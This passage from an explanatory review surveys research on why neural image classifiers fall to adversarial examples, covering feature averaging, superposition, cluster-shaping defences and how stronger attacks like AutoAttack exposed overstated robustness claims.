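A network can compute the same score with two ReLU units, one that adds up the coordinates along the centres of class A and one that does the same for class B. This maps every centre of class A to the activation vector (1, 0) and every centre of class B to (0, 1), so each class collapses to a single point, with a margin of 0.71 in activation space. But the layer can stretch distances by a factor of √50, or about 7.1, so that margin only guarantees robustness to input changes smaller than 0.71/7.1 = 0.1. A layer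 with one unit per centre doesn't stretch distances, but it leaves the 50 clusters of each class as far from one another as they are from the other class. In this example, the layer with the tighter class clusters is therefore the more fragile one.

One ReLU unit per centre doesn't make the network robust if the readout adds up the units of each class. An attacker can lower the one active unit and slightly raise all 50 units of the other class, which changes the answer at a distance of 1/√51, or 0.14. Squaring each activation before adding restores the margin of 0.71, because small activations then add very little to the sum.

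### Which solution does training find?

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training a two-layer ReLU network on clustered data leads to a fragile solution. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with centres that have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The examples scatter around the centres with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each direction, and each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters.

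Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the method of training influences which one a network ends up with. This tendency is called implicit bias. The proof uses an earlier result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the average loss on n training examples ever falls below 1/n, the direction of the weights θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

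minimise ½|θ|² such that y · (network's score for x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y)

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution. Frei and colleagues show that, with high probability, every stationary point gives a network that classifies new examples well, provided the number of training examples is at least k · ln²(d) and not astronomically large. They also show that a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes the label of nearly every new example. It points along the signed sum of the centres, like the attack in the 100-cluster example, so the same perturbation works on nearly all inputs and against every network that this training can produce, regardless of the number of hidden units.

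Frei and colleagues construct a robust network for the same data, with a unit for each centre and a threshold that keeps the unit at zero for examples from other clusters. An attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to change this network's answer. So the fragility comes from the solution that gradient flow reaches, not from the data or a lack of units.

### Changing the activation function

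Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, suggest that a different activation function would lead training to the robust solution. For an input x and a unit with weight vector w, their polynomial ReLU (pReLU) computes

ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / |w|ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. Higher powers reduce the output when x and w point in different directions.

The effect on training depends on how strongly each cluster pulls on a unit's weights. If training starts from very small weights, the units change direction before they grow. During this early phase, a cluster centre pulls on a unit in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of its class. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the same ratio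 as the cosines, so the unit doesn't turn. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to 0.64 and 0.36, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal prove that a classifier built from the class averages fails at an attack length of about 1/√k, while one built from the individual centres, with p at least 2, withstands attacks of length up to about √2/2. They only conjecture that training reaches the first classifier when p = 1 and the second when p is 3 or somewhat more. Their partial proof covers the early phase of training on a data set of the exact centres.

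Their experiment on artificial data supports the conjecture. They trained networks of 2,000 units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1, the units with the most influence on the score aligned with the two class averages. With p = 3, they aligned with the individual centres, and the network was much more robust.

On MNIST, higher powers made networks more robust with hardly any effect on ordinary accuracy:

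| Attack budget | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The theory may not explain these gains. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the units didn't learn the individual digits. The hidden activations varied in more directions with higher p, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this weaker collapse explains the robustness. A high p also makes gradients small for units that point away from the input, so gradient-based attacks may be missing some adversarial examples.

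The benefit also appeared on photographs. Min and Vidal used activations from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet to sort the 256 classes of another dataset into ten arbitrary groups. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p.

### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a slightly different setting. The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the readout weights are fixed, and gradient descent takes small, finite steps from very small starting weights. After enough steps, the units that add to the score for class A all have nearly the same weight vector, which is proportional to the average of class A's centres, and likewise for class B. The network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for perturbations with a length of order √(d/k).

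They also prove that finer labels prevent this averaging. If each training example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of length on the order of √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The robust result depends on gradient descent as well as on the finer labels. Li and colleagues describe a network whose unit for each cluster combines that cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. This network assigns almost every example to the right cluster and has a loss close to zero, yet it is as fragile as the averaging network.

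They then merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained new final layers on top of a ResNet18 that had learned to classify CIFAR-10. They used each class's mean activation vector as its feature. With two labels, each unit's weights aligned about equally with all five class means in its group, whereas with ten labels they aligned mainly with one class mean. This shows averaging on real images, but only after the ResNet18 had already sorted the images into clusters.

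In a more realistic test, they trained ResNet18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with either two labels or ten. They combined the ten-label networks' outputs into two classes for a fair comparison. As the perturbations grew, the ten-label networks had higher robust accuracy than the two-label networks.

### From artificial clusters to photographs

The theorems apply to two-layer networks trained on artificial data whose clusters already exist in input space. With photographs, a deep network has to create the clusters, and the theorems don't describe how features combine over many layers. Because the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, the theorems also leave out most interference between features that share directions, and this interference is another possible cause of fragility.

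The required numbers of dimensions and examples are unrealistic too. Frei and colleagues' conditions allow at most nine clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image when the centres are exactly perpendicular and the scatter is only about 2% as long as a centre. With the widest scatter they consider, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. For k clusters, Li and colleagues need on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions and at least on the order of k⁷ training examples. Ignoring constant factors, ten clusters would require 10 billion dimensions and at least 10 million examples.

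The effect doesn't seem to need such extreme conditions. Li and colleagues saw clear averaging with ten artificial clusters in 3,072 dimensions and only 1,000 training examples.

Averaging is less certain to make a large difference for photographs. In the k-cluster example, the nearest-centre margin is √(k/2) times the margin of the signed sum, which is a factor of only 2.2 for ten clusters. A space of 3,072 dimensions can hold at most 3,072 perpendicular centres, which would give a factor of 39. Averaging could therefore explain a very fragile network only if photographs contained far more separate features than CIFAR-10 has classes. Li and colleagues conjecture something similar, that deep networks combine many local, meaningful features into one that predicts the class but is easy to reverse.

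An ordinary CIFAR-10 network already trains with ten labels and is still fragile. Labels for parts of objects would be a stronger test. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which such labels made object recognition substantially more robust.

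## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause the vulnerability?

The theorems about feature averaging assume that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, so a change along one centre's direction hardly affects the others. But a layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in activation space. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some of their directions must overlap, and changing one feature then alters the readings of others. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it could help explain adversarial examples.

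### How features interfere

Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. To read feature j, we take the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over all i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the correct reading. The rest is interference, which is zero only if the other active features are perpendicular to feature j or their contributions cancel.

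Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. For example, a single unit can store two features in opposite directions, as h = a₁ − a₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as two such features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

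An attacker can make many slight interferences add up. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, so that any two directions have a dot product of about 0.2 or −0.2. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature j is wrong by only 0.2, and subtracting 0.3 before a ReLU removes the error. Now the attacker raises each of the other 99 features by 0.05 if it overlaps positively with j and lowers it by 0.05 if it overlaps negatively. The reading of feature j becomes

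99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1

Feature j now seems fully present, although the attacker did not change it. The attacker's changes have a combined length of √99 × 0.05, or about 0.5, while raising feature j itself to 1 would take a change of length 1. If the 99 small changes had random signs, the false reading would typically be only about 0.1.

The attacker can move the reading slightly further by also changing feature j. With k features spread evenly over m dimensions, the best perturbation then moves the reading √(k/m) times as far as it could without superposition. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is about 2.2.

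### Changing the amount of superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues studied small models that squeeze a list of sparse features x through a layer with fewer units and then try to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't help, because packing features together is the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

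In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 such models with 100 features and 20 units, varying the share of active features from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each model with a single gradient step, limited to 10% of the average input length, and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. As the features became sparser, the models packed more of them into the 20 units and became more vulnerable.

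The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, which is called antipodal superposition. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this drop. A likely reason is that each feature then interferes only with its opposite, and when that opposite is active, it pushes the feature's reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

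Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, comparing models with the same sparsity, and found that adversarial training made the models less vulnerable and lowered their number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Many robust models resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, which is further evidence that how the features are arranged matters.

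These experiments are good evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in the toy models. But the models reconstruct features and have no classes, so "vulnerable" means that the reconstruction gets worse, not that a label changes.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training lowers superposition by making a model give up fragile features. Elimadi trained the same kind of toy model on 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. The design made this outcome very likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so no model could have reconstructed the weak features reliably under attack.

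### Estimating superposition in image networks

Nobody has a full list of the features in an image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18s, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per vector, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition.

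This is weaker evidence than the toy models provide. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only whether adversarial training affects it. The autoencoder's error is also an indirect measure of superposition. They could think of no other reason for it to fall, but it also depends on how many features are active at once, even if none overlap. For example, eight directions can perfectly reconstruct a vector with eight equally strong, perpendicular features active, but they miss half the squared length of a vector with sixteen, although there is no superposition in either case.

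They also counted the autoencoder's active features in the last stage of a ResNet18. The average was 126 for ordinary pictures, 128 after FGSM and 351 after PGD. An attack that exploits interference between many features should raise the count, as PGD did. But the count might also rise because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures needs more features to describe any unusual activation vector.

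Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, the estimates from autoencoders correlated with the reference values at 0.94.

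On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training as much as doubled F when networks had to distinguish two classes, and lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later layers gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has capacity to spare and removes them when it doesn't.

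They present this as evidence against the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The result does refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition as they measure it, but it less clearly refutes the causal claim, because F doesn't measure how much features overlap. A wide network may be able to add features in nearly perpendicular directions, which would cause little interference.

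### Predicting the best attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unknown features by treating the classes as features. In a linear readout, the score of class c is w_c · h, so the network measures evidence for that class along the direction of the weight vector w_c.

In their toy task, the input contains one or more numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear encoder W_e compresses the input x into m units, and a linear readout turns these into scores for the k classes. To push an input from class j towards class t, an attacker adds a perturbation δ that raises the difference between the two scores. This difference changes by

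(w_t − w_j) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_j)

For a given length, δ has the greatest effect when it points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_t − w_j). If v_i is the direction that input number i adds to h, the best perturbation changes that number in proportion to v_i · (w_t − w_j).

An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how an attack from one class to another can also use a third. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, 1)/√2. The readout uses the same directions, and the attacker wants to move an input from class 1 to class 2. The best changes to the three inputs are in the proportions −1, 1 and 0, so the attacker doesn't change the input for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2 instead, the proportions are −1, 1 and −√2. The input for class 3 now changes the most, because lowering it moves h away from class 1 and towards class 2.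 An attack of the same length is also about 1.4 times as effective. Both networks compress three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the perturbations this formula predicts with those PGD found. Identical directions would score 1, and random perturbations scored about 0.

| Classes | Units | Cosine similarity |
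|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

This close match is not strong evidence for superposition. The derivation works for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap, and PGD should find roughly the best direction in either case.

Varying the compression is a better test. With as many units as classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of the 1,000 attacks at each budget tested produced an adversarial example. An attack counted as successful only if the network's answer changed and the true class, recalculated from the altered input, stayed the same. The next table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

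| Units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per unit, probably because ordinary errors and perturbations that change the true class also lower it. The added difficulty of distinguishing more classes can't explain the steep fall, because ten classes in five units gave 87.2%, while only six classes in two units gave 31.0%.

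In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. Together, these tests show that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples in this task.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

The formula also gives a geometric reason why an attack on one network can fool another. Suppose a second network has the same class and encoder directions as the first, but rotated by a matrix Q. Rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so

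(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_j) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_j)

The same perturbation therefore works best against both networks as long as their features overlap in the same way, even if their activation vectors point in completely different directions.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to occur together in the training data. They expected networks to arrange features that are often active together so that they interfere less, and therefore expected separately trained networks to have similar geometries. For six classes in two units, they trained networks from different random starts and measured how closely the overlaps between features in one network correlated with those in another. The correlation averaged 0.18 when classes occurred independently, 0.47 when they occurred in pairs, and 0.92 when each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a circular order. The share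 of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 33% to 98% across these three conditions.

This account is compatible with the idea that networks share fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how networks arrange what they learn. On the second account, a feature can be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

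Image classifiers also arrange their classes consistently. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the readout. With a two-unit bottleneck, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.99 between training runs. With ten units, the correlation was 0.80. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie closer together. But transformers pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures reached near 100% accuracy after further training on CIFAR-10, and their classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If overlap between classes is the main reason for transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these pretrained networks. Checking this would be a useful test of the theory.

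### Attacks on vision transformers

In an image classifier, many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class directions, so the formula for the toy task doesn't apply directly. Stevinson and colleagues therefore compared two lists for each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t. One list gives the overlap of every class c with the direction of the attack:

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

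The other list gives the effect of the pixel perturbation δ on each class score, estimated from the gradient of that score. They left out the source and target classes, which an attack affects by design, and correlated the two lists. For example, when they perturbed a truck image so that the network classified it as a car, the horse score also fell and the ship score rose, as expected from the overlaps.

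The next table gives this correlation for CIFAR-10, along with the average overlap between class directions and the accuracy with and without a PGD attack at a budget of 2/255.

| Units in the bottleneck | Average overlap | Correlation | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
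| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widens from two units to ten. Part of this drop comes from the measurement itself. With two units, every activation vector lies in a plane, and an attack that raises the target score above the source score can't move it in a direction far from w_t − w_s. With ten units, the network can form the symmetric arrangement found in neural collapse, in which any two of the ten class directions have a cosine of −1/9. The average overlap of 0.12 is close to 1/9 in size. In that arrangement, every other class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so every r_c is zero and there is almost no pattern to predict.

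The low correlation therefore means that overlap between classes no longer shapes the attack, though it doesn't mean the attack is weaker. Accuracy under attack barely changed as the bottleneck widened, although the average overlap fell by four fifths. The network with the most overlap was slightly more robust in relative terms. Under attack, it still correctly classified 20% of the pictures it had got right unaltered, compared with 15% for the network with ten units.

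Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of reduced capacity. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy fell on both unaltered pictures and pictures with blur, noise and other common corruptions, while accuracy under attack was about equally low at every width. The results are also evidence against the idea that overlap between classes determines how vulnerable an image classifier is, because removing the compression made hardly any difference in the vision transformer, although it removed the adversarial examples in the toy task. However, accuracy under attack was so low at every width that the attack may have been too strong to show an effect, and a smaller attack budget might reveal one.

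Other data sets and networks gave similar correlations. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.80 with two units to 0.33 with ten, while accuracy stayed at or above 94%. The low accuracy of the vision transformer with two units therefore doesn't account for the trend. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the vision transformer's correlation was still 0.34 with 100 units. The average overlap was 0.06, compared with 0.01 in a fully symmetric arrangement, so classes can overlap even when there is room to keep them apart.

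### Ordinary classifiers and weight decay

Most classifiers have no such bottleneck. A typical ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, far more than it needs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, yet it is easy to fool. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the class directions must share dimensions, but if they are spread evenly, the formula from the 100-feature example gives a factor of only √(1,000/512), or about 1.4. Packing classes into the last hidden layer is therefore unlikely to explain most of ordinary classifiers' vulnerability.

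Strong weight decay can have the same effect as a bottleneck, because it encourages a network to use fewer directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 units before the readout and increasing amounts of weight decay. They estimated the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations.

| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation |
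|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The correlation is high only when the effective dimension is at most nine, the number of dimensions ten classes need for the symmetric arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues used the weakest weight decay, 0.1, in their bottleneck experiments, and without a bottleneck it gave a correlation of only 0.14. Weight decay can therefore create interference in a wide network, but only when it is several times as strong as their usual setting. They suggest that such regularisation may make networks more vulnerable. The correlations alone can't confirm this, because in the bottleneck experiments a large change in correlation came with almost no change in accuracy under attack.

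Superposition in earlier layers could still be important. A hidden layer may represent many more features, such as textures and parts of objects, than there are classes, and Gorton and Lewis argue that interference can build up from layer to layer. In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues looked for these features with sparse autoencoders in a CLIP vision transformer. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The network still misclassified 98% to 99% of the attacked pictures when they did this at the three earlier layers they tested, and 89% when they did it at a late one. The reconstructed features therefore carry most of the attack's effect, but this doesn't show that the attack works by exploiting their overlap.

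### Sufficient, or the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, and they argue that it can explain every major observation about them. On their account, perturbations look like noise because they change many unrelated features at once, and adversarial training lowers accuracy because a network with less interference can represent fewer features. These explanations are plausible, but other theories explain many of the same observations. Their direct evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from toy models.

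Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so they expect superposition to matter most in networks with little capacity and perhaps much less in others.

The evidence supports the modest claim. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s was easy to fool, although it had no hidden layer in which to pack features. The networks in Frei and colleagues' theorem are fragile although the cluster centres in their data are nearly perpendicular. The units in those networks add up the centres of each class, which could be seen as squeezing many clusters into a few directions. But this doesn't meet Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that a decoder can still recover each feature. Once a network has added 50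 clusters into a single number, no decoder can recover which of them was present.

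## Does reshaping the clusters make a network robust?

Changing the amount of superposition in a toy model changes how vulnerable the model is, and researchers can test the role of class clusters in the same way. If a network is easy to fool because its clusters are too close together, then training it to make each cluster tighter and move the clusters further apart should make it robust. Several defences have tried this, but they test the explanation fairly only if robustness is measured with strong attacks, and the first attacks on them were weak.

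### Tighter clusters, further apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples mainly on the closeness of different classes in activation space. They give each class a centre c, which the network learns along with its weights, and add a second loss to the usual one. For a picture of class y with activation vector h, the added loss is

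|h − c_y| − average over the other classes j of ( |h − c_j| + |c_y − c_j| )

Lowering this loss pulls each picture towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres, and it moves the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer residual network. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the ordinary network kept 0.01% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The network with the new loss kept 27.2%, and adding adversarial training raised this to 46.7%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed above 90%. Applying the loss only to the first layer did not improve robustness.

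Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the centres before training and never move them. Each centre has length 10, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible, which for ten classes gives the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. Their loss replaces the usual one:

½ |h − c_y|²

They started from an earlier argument that robust learning needs more training examples than ordinary learning. They couldn't add examples, but hoped that packing the existing ones densely around the centres would have a similar effect. Under a fifty-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.6% with the usual loss to 24.8% with theirs. Randomly placed centres gave 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from tightening the clusters rather than spacing them evenly.

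### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, retested both defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD with 100 steps. One of these uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

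The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, beside the figure that Croce and Hein list as originally reported.

| Training | Reported | PGD, usual loss | PGD, nine targets | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
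| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Without adversarial training, neither way of shaping the clusters gave any real robustness. With adversarial training, a network using Pang and colleagues' loss was no more robust than Mądry and colleagues' older network, and it was less accurate on unaltered pictures (80.9% against 87.1%). The networks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

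The margin-and-stretch inequality suggests why the defences failed: both losses act on the margin but don't limit how much the layers stretch a perturbation. Mustafa and colleagues' loss can also fall without any useful change to the network. In the two-unit example with cats around (4, 1) and dogs around (1, 4), the cat at (3, 1) has a loss of 1 − (3.6 + 4.2), or about −6.8. Multiplying all activations and centres by ten lowers the loss to about −68, but if the readout is scaled down to match, every label stays the same and every successful attack still works.

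Mustafa and colleagues state a condition that would guarantee robustness. The gap between classes must be more than twice the furthest distance an attack within the budget can move an activation vector. The condition is sound, but their added loss controls only the gap, not that distance.

Pang and colleagues' fixed centres rule out this kind of scaling. Their centres are 14.9 apart, so a picture mapped exactly to its centre has a margin of about 7.5. A perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel value has length 1.7, so it succeeds only if the layers stretch it more than fourfold. The loss is measured at the training pictures, so it does not directly limit how fast the activations change between them.

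### How gradients can mislead an attacker

The original tests overestimated robustness for different reasons. Mustafa and colleagues' PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original picture, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps push it in the same direction, so the attack often doesn't use the full budget. A better version of the attack, run for 100 steps, cut accuracy to 8%.

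For Pang and colleagues' network, the usual loss itself was misleading. Suppose a picture lies at its class centre and each class's score is the dot product of the activation vector with that class's centre. The right class scores 100 and every other class scores −11.1, so the network gives each wrong class a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if the decision boundary is very close. This would explain why a cross-entropy attack left 89% of the pictures correctly classified. The attack aimed at the nine wrong classes uses ratios of score differences, which don't change when all the scores grow by the same factor.

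Pang and colleagues knew that the usual loss might be a poor guide for an attack, so they designed theirs to increase their own loss, pushing activation vectors away from the correct centre. But a vector can move far from its centre without getting closer to another class, for instance by moving straight outwards from the origin. That may be why accuracy under their attack was still 24.8%.

Gradients can also mislead when the network's scores are jagged. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. If an undefended network rounds its scores very finely, their slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack fails. But the rounding hardly moves the boundary, and an attacker can still find it by comparing the scores of slightly different pictures.

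Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that deliberately makes a network's scores jagged. At every layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the picture alters which units are among the k largest, and the loss jumps. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient at a point describes the loss only very close to that point. Its designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each picture, followed the average for 100 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

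That is far below what adversarial training achieves alone. The defence had weakened the training, because PGD couldn't reliably find adversarial examples for the network to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same loss of robustness in many combined defences.

Researchers have rules of thumb for spotting misleading gradients. An attack should do more damage with many steps than with one, with a larger budget than with a smaller one, and with gradients than without them. Mustafa and colleagues checked all of these, and their network passed because its gradients were informative enough. Their attack was too weak. Pang and colleagues' network would have failed the last check, since Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did far more damage than PGD with the usual loss.

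AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It left a network that keeps only the k largest activations with 18.5% robust accuracy, while an attack designed for that defence left it with almost none.

### Mixing the classes instead

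In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019), Frosst, Papernot and Hinton trained networks to mix the classes in the hidden layers instead of clustering them, while still training the output to separate them. To mix the classes, they raised the hidden layers' soft nearest neighbor loss, which is low when a picture's close neighbours in activation space share its class. They reported slightly better accuracy on new pictures. Inputs unlike the training data also became easier to detect, because in the hidden layers they had unusually few neighbours from the class that the network predicted.

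This could help to detect an attack, but it doesn't keep the network's label correct. An attacker can also try to give the altered picture the same kind of neighbours as an ordinary picture, as well as the same label. Sabour and colleagues' method does this directly by copying a guide picture's activations.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea against a detector that adds noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores stay stable. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture of another class and perturbed the attacked picture until its scores matched that picture's. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks. When they also made the match hold under noise, the detector caught none.

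### A target ratio for every layer

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, return to shaping clusters, but set a target for the separation instead of maximising it. They train the network one layer at a time. The earlier layers stay frozen, and the current layer minimises

|d_F / d_B − α| + β × (classification loss)

Here d_F is the average squared distance between activation vectors of different classes, d_B is the same average within classes, and α is the target ratio, slightly above one. Each hidden layer gets its classification loss from a fixed random readout, which is then discarded. A final readout is trained on the output of the last hidden layer.

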